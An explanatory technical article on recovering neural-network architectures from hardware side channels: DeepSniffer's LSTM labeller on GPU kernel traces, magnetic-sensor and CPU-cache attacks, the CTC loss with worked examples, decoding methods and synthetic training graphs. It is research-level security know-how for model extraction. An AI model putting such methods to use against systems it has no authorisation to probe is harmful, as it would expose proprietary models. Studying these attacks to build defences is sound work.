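Hu and colleagues measured the value of context by comparing the LSTM with a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network that labels each kernel without seeing the others. Both models used the features available to someone watching the memory bus, including the dependency distance.

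| | Simple chains | Networks with shortcuts and branches |
|---|---|---|
| Single-kernel classifier | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| LSTM with context | 0.065 | 0.104 |

The LSTM's layer error rate is about a third of the classifier's on chains and about a fifth on the most complex networks. Its advantage grows because the classifier's error rises sharply, while the LSTM's rises only slightly.

Context may not explain the whole gap. If a convolution runs as four kernels, the single-kernel classifier produces four labels, which have to be reduced to one. Hu and colleagues don't explain how they did this. A crude method would have added errors in the number of layers, even where the classifier had labelled every kernel correctly. The figures of 30% and 50% at the start of this section come from the same experiment, so they too are probably layer error rates, not shares of mislabelled kernels.

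I still expect context to account for much of the difference, because the batch normalisation and ReLU kernels are hard to tell apart without it.

### Labelling a magnetic signal

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, applied a recurrent network to a magnetic signal, which they recorded with a $3 sensor placed within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable. The current in the cable changes with the GPU's work, which changes the magnetic field around it. The GPU briefly idles between kernels, causing a sharp drop in the signal.

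The sensor took 47,000 readings per second, or one every 21 microseconds. Kernels 3, 4 and 5 in the invented trace last between 8 and 12 microseconds, so the sensor would read each of them at most once. Maia and colleagues solved this by giving the network many images at once, typically 64 to 96 for ImageNet networks, which makes each kernel run longer.

Their labeller is a bidirectional LSTM. One LSTM reads the signal forwards and another backwards, so the label for kernel 3 would depend on the addition after it as well as the convolution before it. The labeller has two such layers of size 128 and processes 128 readings at a time, about 2.7 milliseconds. It assigns each reading to one of 12 types of operation, including five activation functions where DeepSniffer has only ReLU.

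The training loss is also different. Maia and colleagues used cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p_i(y_i)$ over all readings, where $p_i(y_i)$ is the probability that the labeller gave to the correct label of reading $i$. This requires a correct label for every reading, whereas DeepSniffer's CTC loss needs only the correct layer sequence. The researchers obtained the labels by running a profiler on their own GPU. Because the profiler and the sensor used different clocks, the researchers ran a short burst of heavy computation before each inference and aligned the two records at the resulting spike.

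On a Titan V, the labeller classified 96.8% of readings correctly. The results for some of the operations are less even:

| Operation | F1 score | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 0.994 | 447,968 |
| Batch normalisation | 0.954 | 47,440 |
| ReLU | 0.911 | 28,512 |
| Fully connected | 0.846 | 10,783 |
| Max pooling | 0.806 | 4,045 |
| Sigmoid | 0.588 | 8,744 |
| Average pooling | 0.499 | 675 |

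Convolutions account for about 75% of all readings, so a program that always answered "convolution" would label about 75% of them correctly. The edit distance is a better test because it gives a short ReLU the same weight as a long convolution. Maia and colleagues recovered the exact sequence of operations for 40 of 64 test networks. The average distance across all 64, divided by the length of the true sequence, was 0.118, so the other 24 networks must have averaged about 0.31.

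Accuracy also depends on knowing which GPU the target uses. Training on one GTX 1080 and testing on another gave 94.5% accuracy. When the training data came only from other GPU models, accuracy ranged from 61.3% on an older GTX 960 to 93.9% on a GTX 1080, where the training data included similar cards.

### Sequence models on CPU traces

*NASPY* (Lou, Guo and colleagues, 2022) studied networks designed by neural architecture search, in which a program looks for a good architecture. These networks contain less common operations, such as dilated convolutions, whose filters skip some input values. The traces came from a CPU's cache and recorded when the target called either of two functions that load data for matrix multiplication. Keeping only the entries with a call reduced a raw trace from more than five million entries to about 5,000.

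Lou and colleagues compared two labellers. One combined a convolution layer with a bidirectional gated recurrent unit (a simpler relative of the LSTM) and the CTC loss. The other was a transformer, which compares all positions in the sequence directly instead of keeping a running memory. The recurrent model had an error rate of 3.2% and the transformer 11.3%, even though the transformer was twice as large and took three times as long to train. With 30% random noise added, the error rate was 11.5% for the recurrent model and 20.8% for the transformer.

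Lou and colleagues blame the length of the traces, which made the transformer computationally demanding and difficult to train. Transformers now routinely handle much longer sequences, so I read this as a result about a one-layer transformer trained on 8,000 examples, not as evidence of a lasting advantage for recurrent networks.

In these traces, the labeller instead uses context to detect pooling, which leaves no entry because it does no matrix multiplication. The labeller can detect it only from the time between the operations on either side. To help with this, the researchers added two labels to the training sequences, one for a gap between operations and one for a gap inside an operation. Both models made more errors without these labels.

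DeepCache, another attack on CPUs, uses much less context. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a recurrent network splits the cache trace into segments at abrupt changes. The attack then compares each segment with a database of known layers. An unusual layer order should affect this method less, but each segment must be distinctive enough to recognise on its own. In DeepSniffer's traces, batch normalisation and ReLU kernels are not that distinctive.

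### When a network breaks the usual order

A labeller that relies on habits will tend to label a network as if it followed them, even when it doesn't. Suppose kernel 3 had been a ReLU, because the designer left out batch normalisation and applied the ReLU before the addition. With the probabilities in the example, its neighbours favour batch normalisation by (0.70 / 0.28) × (0.40 / 0.05) = 20 to 1. The measurements favour ReLU by only 1.5 to 1, so the labeller would wrongly label it batch normalisation with high confidence.

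Well-known networks also depart from the usual design. Hu and colleagues list DenseNet among the networks that follow it, but DenseNet's blocks start with batch normalisation and ReLU and put the convolution last. Most pairs of neighbouring layers stay the same because the blocks repeat. The order differs where branches join. In DenseNet, batch normalisation comes directly after a concatenation, whereas every block in DeepSniffer's random training networks starts with a convolution or a fully connected layer.

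DeepSniffer's published mistakes look like cases where it predicted a common layer sequence instead of the actual one. In the second half of each ResNet-34 block, batch normalisation is followed directly by addition, but the preprint's prediction has a ReLU between them in the last two blocks. The 2020 paper's prediction for ResNet-18 also has an extra ReLU after a batch normalisation. Three errors are too few to establish the cause, and Hu and colleagues did not test networks with a deliberately unusual layer order.

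Maia and colleagues turned some of the habits into rules. After the LSTM labels the signal, their program merges neighbouring operations of the same type and removes sequences they considered implausible, such as pooling before an activation function. But max pooling and ReLU give the same result in either order, and pooling first leaves fewer values for ReLU to process, so a designer could sensibly choose the order that the program treats as an error.

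The LSTM handled unusual orders better. Maia and colleagues tested a possible defence by inserting extra convolutions, normalisations and pooling operations whose results the network never used. They report that the LSTM had no trouble labelling these, but give no error rate. A clear enough signal can apparently override the ordering patterns it has learned, so the risk of mislabelling is greatest for kernels whose signals are ambiguous.

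Training on a wider variety of layer orders would make a labeller less biased but also make context less informative. If batch normalisation and ReLU were equally likely in every position, the probabilities for kernel 3 would return to 40% and 60%, and the labeller would again pick the wrong label.

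## Training without kernel-by-kernel labels: the CTC loss

To train the LSTM, Hu and colleagues ran thousands of randomly generated networks and recorded their traces. They knew each network's layer sequence because their own program had built it, but a trace doesn't show which kernels belong to which layer. In the earlier example, six kernels came from a convolution, a batch normalisation and a ReLU. Even if the order of the three layers is known, there are ten ways to divide the kernels among them. The only correct one assigns four kernels to the convolution and one to each of the other layers.

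Training a labeller ordinarily requires a correct label at every step. Speech researchers also lacked these labels, because a transcript lists the sounds in a recording without their start and end times. One solution was to estimate an alignment with a hidden Markov model (a statistical model that moves through a series of unobserved states), train a neural network on it, and then use the combined system to estimate a better alignment. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves, Fernández and colleagues, 2006) removed the need to choose an alignment by introducing a training loss, CTC, that adds up the probabilities of every alignment that gives the correct sequence.

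### The blank and the merging rule

For each kernel, the labeller assigns a probability to every layer type and to a blank symbol, which means "no new label". An alignment is a choice of one symbol per kernel. CTC turns an alignment into a layer sequence by merging consecutive repeats of the same symbol and then removing the blanks.

| Symbols on four kernels | After merging repeats | After dropping blanks |
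|---|---|---|
| Conv, Conv, Conv, ReLU | Conv, ReLU | Conv, ReLU |
| Conv, blank, blank, ReLU | Conv, blank, ReLU | Conv, ReLU |
| Conv, blank, Conv, ReLU | Conv, blank, Conv, ReLU | Conv, Conv, ReLU |

The first two rows both describe a single convolution followed by a ReLU. In the last row, the blank keeps two convolutions apart. Dropping the blanks before merging would put the two convolutions side by side and turn them into one.

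According to Graves's later book, *Supervised Sequence Labelling with Recurrent Neural Networks*, the first version of CTC had no blank, so it could not produce the same label twice in a row, and the network had to keep predicting one label until the next one began. On a kernel trace, the network would have to recognise every auxiliary kernel of a Winograd convolution as part of a convolution. With the blank, it can label the most distinctive of those kernels and leave the rest blank.

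### From alignments to a loss

Let $y_t(k)$ be the probability that the labeller gives to symbol $k$ at kernel $t$. The probability of an alignment $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T)$ is the product of the probabilities of its symbols. The probability of a layer sequence $L$ is the sum over all the alignments that reduce to it, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that sum for the true sequence $L^*$:

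$$P(L \mid X) = \sum_{\pi \to L}\ \prod_{t=1}^{T} y_t(\pi_t), \qquad \text{loss} = -\ln P(L^* \mid X)$$

Hu and colleagues minimise this loss. It is zero when the labeller assigns all its probability to alignments of the true sequence, however it divides that probability among them.

A small example has three kernels and only two layer types. Suppose the labeller gives these probabilities:

| | Conv | ReLU | Blank |
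|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Kernel 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Kernel 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The true sequence is "Conv, ReLU". Three kernels with three possible symbols each allow 27 alignments, and five of them reduce to the true sequence:

| Kernel 1 | Kernel 2 | Kernel 3 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv | Conv | ReLU | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.196 |
| Conv | ReLU | ReLU | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.147 |
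| Conv | Blank | ReLU | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.147 |
| Conv | ReLU | Blank | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.042 |
| Blank | Conv | ReLU | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056 |

Their probabilities add up to 0.588, so the loss is −ln 0.588 = 0.531. The other 22 alignments account for the remaining 0.412. Most of that comes from alignments that miss a layer and produce only "Conv" (0.156) or only "ReLU" (0.129).

### Computing the sum efficiently

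A real trace has too many alignments to list. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) gives the number as $\binom{T+N}{T-N}$ for $T$ steps and $N$ labels when no two consecutive labels are equal. That is 5 in the example above, but about $2 \times 10^{40}$ for 100 kernels and 50 layers.

The forward recursion avoids the list by merging alignments that have reached the same point. It starts by adding a blank before, between and after the labels. "Conv, ReLU" becomes the extended sequence (blank, Conv, blank, ReLU, blank), which has $2N + 1 = 5$ positions. Let $l'_s$ be the symbol at position $s$, and let $\alpha_t(s)$ be the total probability of all the ways to label the first $t$ kernels that end at position $s$. An alignment can start only with the first blank or the first layer:

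$$\alpha_1(1) = y_1(\text{blank}), \qquad \alpha_1(2) = y_1(l'_2), \qquad \alpha_1(s) = 0 \text{ for } s > 2$$

At each later kernel, an alignment can stay where it is or move forward one position. It can also skip a blank, provided that the layers on either side of the blank are different:

$$\alpha_t(s) = y_t(l'_s)\,\big[\alpha_{t-1}(s) + \alpha_{t-1}(s-1) + \alpha_{t-1}(s-2)\big]$$

The last term drops out if $l'_s$ is a blank or equals $l'_{s-2}$, and any term with a position below 1 is zero. For the example, the recursion fills in this table from left to right:

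| Position | Kernel 1 | Kernel 2 | Kernel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: blank | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.012 |
| 2: Conv | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.042 |
| 3: blank | 0 | 0.21 | 0.114 |
| 4: ReLU | 0 | 0.21 | 0.546 |
| 5: blank | 0 | 0 | 0.042 |

For instance, the entry 0.546 is 0.7 × (0.21 + 0.21 + 0.36). A complete alignment ends on either the last layer or the blank after it, so the total probability is 0.546 + 0.042 = 0.588, the same as before. For 100 kernels and 50 layers, the table has only 10,100 entries, each a sum of at most three terms.

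In practice, programs work with logarithms of these values. A product of 1,500 probabilities of one half is about $10^{-452}$, which is too small for an ordinary floating-point number.

### How the loss trains the labeller

A second pass, from the last kernel to the first, gives the probability of completing the sequence from each position. Combining the two passes shows how much of the 0.588 comes from alignments with a given symbol on a given kernel. Call this share $q_t(k)$. The slope of the loss with respect to the softmax score $z_{t,k}$ is then simple:

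$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial z_{t,k}} = y_t(k) - q_t(k)$$

Training lowers a symbol's score when its current probability is higher than its share, and raises the score when it is lower. The table gives the current probability first and the share second.

| | Conv | ReLU | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel 1 | 0.70 → 0.90 | 0.10 → 0 | 0.20 → 0.10 |
| Kernel 2 | 0.40 → 0.43 | 0.30 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.25 |
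| Kernel 3 | 0.10 → 0 | 0.70 → 0.93 | 0.20 → 0.07 |

This trace provides a strong signal that the first kernel is a convolution and the last is a ReLU. It provides almost no signal about kernel 2, because the layer sequence is correct whichever layer that kernel is assigned to. The labeller has to learn about such kernels from other traces, in which similar kernels appear next to different layers.

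Graves and colleagues plotted these corrections at several stages of training a speech network. At first the network's weights were small and random, so the corrections depended only on the target sequence. The corrections then concentrated around the network's own predictions, and almost disappeared once the network strongly predicted the correct labels. The trained network typically produced brief spikes, one per sound, with blanks in between.

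### Traces that are too short

CTC can assign several kernels to one layer, but never several layers to one kernel. It also needs a blank between two equal labels. A trace of $T$ kernels can therefore produce a sequence of $N$ layers only if

$$T \ge N + r$$

where $r$ is the number of places where a layer directly follows another of the same type. (Hannun's tutorial states the extra length as $2r - 1$, which is right for one repeat but too large for more. Three convolutions in a row need five kernels, not six.)

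"Conv, Conv, ReLU" has $N = 3$ and $r = 1$, so it needs four kernels. With only three, no alignment can keep the two convolutions separate and still include the ReLU, so the sequence has probability zero whatever the LSTM outputs, and the loss is infinite.

The limit rarely matters if the labels cover all seven layer types and the network runs without a compiler. Batch normalisation or ReLU usually separates one convolution from the next. ResNet-34 has no two adjacent layers of the same type, so its trace needs only at least as many kernels as layers. Convolutions that run as several kernels make the trace longer, so the limit is easier to meet.

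It becomes a real restriction when each layer runs as a single kernel and the labels leave out the layers in between. Li and colleagues label only convolutions, fully connected layers, max pooling and softmax (the final layer, which turns scores into probabilities), because their compiler normally merges the other layers into these. VGG-19, one of their test networks, therefore has 25 labels: 16 convolutions in five groups, a pooling layer after each group, three fully connected layers and a softmax. Thirteen of these labels repeat the one before, so CTC needs at least 38 kernels. If VGG-19 ran with one kernel per label, its trace would have only 25, and the labeller could not produce the correct sequence however much it was trained.

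Neither the DeepSniffer papers nor the paper by Li and colleagues discusses this limit. Li and colleagues' compiled Winograd convolutions ran as more than one kernel, which would have helped by lengthening the traces. The near-zero error rates their paper reports on random networks also imply that few traces were too short, unless they handled repeated labels specially.

Machine-learning libraries have offered several such treatments. The source file TensorFlow's *ctc ops* (2021), from Google's machine-learning framework, has three relevant settings, all of which leave standard CTC unchanged by default:

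- One setting merges repeated labels in the target before training. "Conv, Conv, ReLU" becomes "Conv, ReLU", which fits the trace but teaches the labeller to undercount convolutions.
- Another ignores examples whose label sequence is longer than the input. Training can continue, but without those networks.
- The third turns off the merging of repeated symbols, so that every non-blank symbol counts as a new layer.

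Turning off merging reduces the requirement to $T \ge N$. In the three-kernel example, the alignment "Conv, Conv, ReLU" would then mean two convolutions and a ReLU, with a probability of 0.196. The probability of "Conv, ReLU" would fall from 0.588 to 0.245. However, the labeller must then output each layer's label on exactly one of its kernels and blanks on the rest. TensorFlow's *ctc loss* documents the current function, which no longer has these settings.

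A simpler fix is to feed each kernel's features to the labeller twice, which gives $2T$ input steps. This is always enough if every layer has its own kernel, because $N$ is then at most $T$, and $N + r$ is at most $2N - 1$. The later RNN transducer, from *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012), removes the limit by allowing several outputs at one input step.

### Greedy decoding and beam search

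After training, a decoder finds a likely layer sequence for a new trace. Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol at each kernel, merges repeats and drops blanks. In the worked example, it picks Conv, Conv and ReLU, which merge into the correct sequence, "Conv, ReLU".

Greedy decoding finds the most probable alignment, which may not give the most probable layer sequence. Suppose a trace has three kernels. The first is certainly a convolution, and each of the other two has a probability of 0.4 for batch normalisation and 0.6 for the blank. Greedy decoding chooses the blank both times and returns "Conv", whose probability is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The other three alignments reduce to "Conv, batch normalisation", with a combined probability of 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.64. Greedy decoding misses the batch normalisation layer because the evidence for it is spread over two kernels.

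Beam search works through the trace and keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial sequences. It stores them after merging and dropping blanks, so different alignments of the same sequence add their probabilities together. Keeping two sequences is enough here:

| Partial sequence | After kernel 2 | After kernel 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Conv | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Conv, batch normalisation | 0.40 | 0.64 |

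If the search had kept only one sequence, it would have discarded the correct one after kernel 2. It could have recreated that sequence at kernel 3, but the sequence's probability would have been only 0.24, so the search would have chosen "Conv". A wider beam makes such mistakes less likely but takes longer, and no fixed width guarantees the best answer.

The search must also track whether each partial sequence last ended in a blank. If a sequence ends with a convolution and the next symbol is Conv, that symbol starts a second convolution if it follows a blank and continues the first one otherwise. Hannun therefore stores two probabilities for each partial sequence, one for alignments that end in a blank and one for the rest.

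Graves and colleagues used a related method called prefix search. It repeatedly extends the most promising beginning of a sequence and stops when one complete sequence is more probable than everything still unexplored. Given enough time, it always finds the most probable sequence, but its running time can grow exponentially with input length. To limit this, they cut the input wherever the blank's probability exceeded 99.99% and decoded the pieces separately. This can cause errors when the same label is weakly predicted on both sides of a cut. They still found that prefix search generally did better than greedy decoding.

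Hu and colleagues call their decoder a beam search, but the three-kernel example in their 2019 preprint, which ends with "Conv, BN, ReLU", follows the steps of prefix search. The choice of decoder matters little when the labeller is confident, because one alignment then has most of the probability and all three methods tend to agree. It matters more for ambiguous kernels, such as those of batch normalisation and ReLU.

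### Independent outputs

CTC multiplies the probabilities at different kernels, which treats the outputs as independent given the trace. The LSTM can use earlier kernels as context, but not the symbols the decoder chose for them.

Suppose two kernels have identical measurements. In half of the training networks they are a batch normalisation and then a ReLU, and in the other half the order is reversed. If nothing else in the trace distinguishes the two cases, the labeller might give each layer type a probability of one half at both kernels. CTC multiplies these probabilities, so each correct order gets a quarter. Because CTC also merges repeated symbols, the remaining half is split equally between "batch normalisation" alone and "ReLU" alone, neither of which occurs in training.

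According to Hannun, speech recognisers trained with CTC learn the patterns of a language much less well than models whose outputs depend on one another. Adding a separate language model to the beam search usually gives a good improvement. The equivalent here would be a model of layer order, which could penalise a fully connected layer straight after a convolution. Hu and colleagues compare the context part of DeepSniffer to a language model, but their training loss contains only the CTC term, which the context affects through the LSTM's memory.

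With a separate model of layer order, an analyst could weaken that model for a target network that seemed to break the usual order, without retraining the labeller. Hannun makes the same point about speech, where CTC makes it easy to change the language model when moving from phone conversations between friends to customer support calls. Weakening the layer-order model would reduce the bias described earlier but not remove it, because the LSTM would still have learned some patterns in layer order.

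Another option is a decoder that predicts one operation at a time, using its previous predictions as input. *Mercury* (2023), a study of power measurements from NVIDIA's Deep Learning Accelerator, used a transformer of this kind as well as a recurrent network with CTC.

### Finding where a layer starts and ends

CTC trains a model to output the right layers in the right order, regardless of where in the trace each label falls. Graves concludes in his book that this makes CTC unsuitable in theory for tasks that require the position of each label. In practice, the labels tend to fall close to the right place, and one experiment in the book successfully predicted both labels and approximate positions. But approximate positions may not be good enough for a kernel trace, where a ReLU can last only one step.

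The position of a label also depends on whether the LSTM reads only forwards or in both directions. A forward-only LSTM needs enough evidence before it can output a label, so the label often comes after the sound has ended. DeepSniffer's LSTM apparently reads only forwards, so a convolution's label could come at its last kernel or even during the next layer. An LSTM that reads in both directions may place the label before, during or after the sound. It also tends to put labels that often occur together side by side. Convolution and batch normalisation would be obvious candidates, since they are adjacent throughout ResNet-34.

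The blanks don't show where the layer boundaries are either, because a blank between two labels could belong to the layer already labeled or to the one labeled next.

This matters because DeepSniffer later estimates layer sizes from how much data each ReLU kernel reads. If a ReLU's label comes one kernel late, the estimate uses the next layer's traffic. In the invented trace from the section on kernel features, the convolution read only 0.70 MB of its 0.80 MB input, so a ReLU size estimated from such a kernel would be about 12% too small. Finding how layers connect also requires knowing which kernels, and therefore which memory addresses, belong to each layer. Li and colleagues describe their labeller as locating each layer in the trace before a second model estimates its size, but the CTC loss trains it only to output the layers in the right order.

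One remedy is to fix the predicted layer sequence and find its most probable alignment. The forward recursion can do this if it keeps the largest term at each step instead of adding the terms. In the worked example, the most probable alignment is "Conv, Conv, ReLU", which puts the boundary after kernel 2. But that alignment has only a third of the sequence's probability, so the boundary is much less certain than the sequence.

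### Training with aligned labels

If the researchers know which layer each training kernel belongs to, they can use cross-entropy instead, as Maia and colleagues did for their magnetic signal. Suppose a profiler shows that kernel 2 in the worked example belongs to the convolution. The cross-entropy of the same probabilities, averaged over the three kernels, is then −ln(0.196) / 3 = 0.543. If kernel 2 belongs to the ReLU instead, the cross-entropy is −ln(0.147) / 3 = 0.639. The CTC loss is 0.531 in both cases. With cross-entropy, a single trace therefore trains the labeller to put the boundary in the right place.

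If every kernel has a label, the blank is unnecessary, but a single label per layer type doesn't show where one convolution ends and a neighbouring one begins. Marking that boundary takes two labels per layer type, one for a layer's first kernel and one for any later kernels, so seven layer types need 14 labels. Two single-kernel convolutions followed by a ReLU would then get three "first kernel" labels, so this scheme can represent them with three kernels, which were too few for CTC.

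The case for CTC is stronger in speech than here. Hannun notes that labelling a large speech collection by hand takes prohibitively long. The exact boundary between two sounds is also partly a matter of judgement, and Graves and colleagues point out that step-by-step training penalises a network for misplacing a boundary even when it has recognised the right sound. By contrast, a kernel in an uncompiled network belongs to one definite layer, and software can record which one.

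Researchers can make that record for their training networks because they control the whole system. They can mark the start and end of each layer in the framework's code and use a profiler to match kernels to those marks. Zhu et al. and Maia et al. both used profilers for this. Researchers don't need the same access to the target model, since only the training data requires labels. The training networks should still run on software and hardware similar to the target's, or the labeller will learn the wrong kernels.

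Alignment is harder for closed software that researchers can't mark, and for signals without clear kernel boundaries. *Mercury* used CTC because its power recordings vary in length and operations have no fixed position in them. Maia and colleagues had to synchronise two clocks before they could use their labels. In compiled networks, a fused kernel belongs to several layers at once, so it has no single correct label under either loss.

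DeepSniffer's experiments don't show how much CTC raises or lowers accuracy compared with training on aligned labels. Hu and colleagues' single-kernel classifier had a higher error, but it also lacked context, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Training such a classifier normally requires a label for every kernel, so they must have either had aligned labels or trained it with CTC too, but they don't specify which.

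## Synthetic networks as training data

Training a labeller takes thousands of traces with known layer sequences, and there are too few published architectures to supply them. Hu and colleagues name 17 standard image networks across all their experiments, and 13 of those are versions of VGG, ResNet or DenseNet. A labeller trained on these 17 sequences could memorise them, and no well-known networks would be left for testing. Hu and colleagues therefore trained on randomly generated networks and kept the standard ones for the test. *InferNet* instead trained on 90 known architectures, because its task is to pick the target model from that list.

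Training on random networks prevents memorisation only if the test networks are new. In *Mercury*, each of 160 random networks supplied about 2,700 training traces and 200 test traces, so the labeller had been trained on every layer sequence in the test. The labeller's lowest test error, 2%, shows that it can recognise a familiar network in a new recording, but is weak evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar networks.

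Maia and colleagues trained on a mix of random networks and variants of VGG and ResNet, totalling 500 networks and 70,933 operations. They reasoned that random networks are enough if only the signal of each operation matters, while real networks are closer to what a target probably contains. Their test set also includes four ResNets, so the results on those are a weaker test of how the labeller handles new designs.

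### Why the networks need no training

A synthetic training graph has to run but doesn't have to classify anything, so its weights can stay at their random starting values. This works if a kernel's measurements depend on how much data it handles and hardly at all on the values in that data.

A feature map takes up the same number of bytes whatever values it holds, so memory traffic doesn't depend on those values unless the GPU compresses its data. Recent NVIDIA chips can do this, but only if a program requests it. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) found no sign of compression in ordinary PyTorch data in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*.

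Duration is less certain. Tao and colleagues came across the problem while comparing two communication methods for large language models. The matrix multiplications ran faster in one test because the two tests used different weights. They then timed the same multiplications on an NVIDIA B300, changing only the weights. The percentages are relative to the time for normally distributed weights.

| Weights | One large multiplication | Eight multiplications in one call |
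|---|---|---|
| Normal random | 24.7 ms | 31.1 ms |
| Uniform random | 25.8 ms (+4%) | 31.7 ms (+2%) |
| Random signs, fixed magnitude | 24.2 ms (−2%) | 26.0 ms (−16%) |
| One constant | 24.4 ms (−2%) | 20.6 ms (−34%) |
| All zeros | 19.4 ms (−21%) | 18.9 ms (−39%) |

The two fully random cases differ by only 2% to 4%, and trained weights should resemble them more than zeros or a constant. But Tao and colleagues did not time trained weights, and each figure is the median of five calls on one GPU. They suspect that simpler values flip fewer bits and so use less power, which lets a GPU near its power limit run at a higher clock speed. They also cite an A100 study, run below that limit, in which power changed by almost 40% while the running time stayed the same to the microsecond. The small kernels of an image network rarely push a GPU to its power limit, so the effect on DeepSniffer's traces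 is probably small.

The labeller also tolerates small errors. With 5% random noise in the features, Hu and colleagues measured a layer error rate of 0.08, about the same as the noise-free rate in their preprint. A target model with mostly zero weights could fall outside that noise range, and so could synthetic graphs filled with zeros.

Power and magnetic measurements need more caution. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) found that an A100's power could vary by up to 67% for the same multiplication with different values. Maia and colleagues, however, report that their magnetic signal followed the kind of operation rather than the values. The two findings are compatible if real networks rarely contain anything as extreme as a matrix of identical numbers. *Mercury*, which measured power, trained its random networks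 before recording them.

### The DeepSniffer generator

Hu and colleagues generated 8,500 graphs by joining randomly chosen blocks. The pseudocode below follows their description, with Conv for convolution, BN for batch normalisation and FC for fully connected layer.

```
repeat 8,500 times:
    x = input of the fixed size
    labels = empty list
    repeat a random number of times:
        pick SEQUENTIAL, ADDITION or CONCATENATION at random
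        x = that block applied to x
    x = output layer of the fixed size, applied to x
    run the network and record its kernel trace
    save (trace, labels)
use 80% of the graphs for training and 20% for validation

SEQUENTIAL(x):
    pick (Conv, ReLU) or (Conv, ReLU, Pool),
        or (FC, ReLU) if x is below a size threshold
    insert BN after the first layer, or leave it out
    pick the layer sizes at random

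ADDITION(x):
    y = one or more SEQUENTIAL blocks applied to x
    return Add(x, y)

CONCATENATION(x):
    pick a random number of branches
    build each from SEQUENTIAL and perhaps ADDITION blocks
    return Concat(all branches)

each layer appends its type to labels when it runs
```

The random sizes are each convolution's number of channels, filter size, stride and padding, and each fully connected layer's number of neurons. The description doesn't give the ranges of these sizes, the probability of each block, the number of blocks or the size threshold.

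A working generator also needs a few rules that the pseudocode omits. The two inputs to an addition must have the same size, and the branches of a concatenation must have the same height and width. A convolution can't follow a fully connected layer unless a reshape turns that layer's output back into a feature map.

The size threshold keeps fully connected layers small enough to fit in GPU memory. A fully connected layer has one weight for each pair of an input value and a neuron. Connecting a 224 × 224 × 64 feature map to 1,000 neurons would take 3.2 billion weights, or 12.8 GB, which is more than the K40's 12 GB of memory. Connecting a 7 × 7 × 512 map to the same number of neurons takes only 100 MB.

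Hu and colleagues fixed the input and output sizes because a given platform usually fixes them too. They trained the labeller on 6,800 graphs and kept 1,700 for validation, which shows whether it is memorising the training graphs.

### Generating one graph by hand

Suppose the input is a 32 × 32 colour image, the output has ten classes, and fully connected layers may appear once the feature map is 4 × 4 or smaller. Five random draws could then give this network:

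| Draw | Layers, in order of execution | Output size |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Conv (16 filters, 3 × 3), BN, ReLU, Pool | 16 × 16 × 16 |
| Addition | Conv (16 filters, 3 × 3), ReLU, Add | 16 × 16 × 16 |
| Concatenation | Conv (8 filters, 1 × 1), ReLU; Conv (24 filters, 3 × 3), BN, ReLU; Concat | 16 × 16 × 32 |
| Sequential | Conv (32 filters, 3 × 3, stride 2), ReLU, Pool | 4 × 4 × 32 |
| Sequential | FC (64 neurons), ReLU | 64 |
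| Fixed output | FC (10 neurons) | 10 |

The label sequence is Conv, BN, ReLU, Pool, Conv, ReLU, Add, Conv, ReLU, Conv, BN, ReLU, Concat, Conv, ReLU, Pool, FC, ReLU, FC. The two branches of the concatenation appear one after the other because the GPU runs them sequentially. Labels that followed the drawing of the graph instead of the order of execution would train the labeller on the wrong sequence.

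If each of the five convolutions ran as three kernels and every other layer as one, the trace would have 29 kernels for 19 labels. The labels don't include sizes, so two networks that differ only in their numbers of filters have the same label sequence but different traces.

### A generator for compiled networks

To get training data for compiled networks, Li and colleagues generated 6,000 networks for 32 × 32 images with ten classes, the CIFAR-10 format, and 6,000 for 224 × 224 images with 1,000 classes, the ImageNet format. They ran the first set on a GTX 1660 and the second on an RTX 3090, and used 80% of each set for training.

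Their generator first fixes the number of computational layers. At each step, it adds a convolution with a random number of channels, a block from ResNet or MobileNet (a family of small networks for phones), or a pooling or batch normalisation layer. Fully connected layers come only after all the convolutions, followed by a classification layer and softmax.

The labels leave out layers that the compiler normally merges into others. With softmax added, the graph above would have ten labels instead of 19: Conv, Pool, Conv, Conv, Conv, Conv, Pool, FC, FC, softmax. Four of these repeat the previous label, so CTC would need at least 14 kernels.

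*Mercury* includes layer sizes in its labels and has 12 labels for convolutions, one for each combination of four filter sizes and three channel counts (10, 20 and 30). This gives layer type and size in one step, but the labeller has no correct label for a convolution with 64 output channels, such as VGG's first layer.

### Design habits in the training data

DeepSniffer's block rules are based on how people usually design networks. The sequential blocks use the typical layer order that Hu and colleagues found in published networks. Through training, the model learns that order as a prior, an expectation about which layers follow which.

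The preprint describes these priors as coming from the many families of networks in use. However, the LSTM trained only on random graphs, so it learned the priors from rules that the researchers wrote. The method needs no knowledge of the particular target model, but it assumes that the target follows usual design practice.

The published rules are stricter than real designs. The table compares them with the layer sequence of ResNet-34.

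| Layer | What can come next under the rules | What comes next in ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Batch normalisation or ReLU | Batch normalisation (36 times) |
| Batch normalisation | ReLU | ReLU (17), addition (16), convolution (3) |
| ReLU | Pooling, a merge or the next block | Convolution (31), pooling (2) |
| Addition | A concatenation or the next block | ReLU (16) |

Taken literally, the rules exclude 35 of the 123 pairs of neighbouring layers in ResNet-34. Yet the prediction printed in Hu and colleagues' preprint gets 33 of those 35 right. The two it gets wrong have the extra ReLU noted earlier, which is what the rules would produce.

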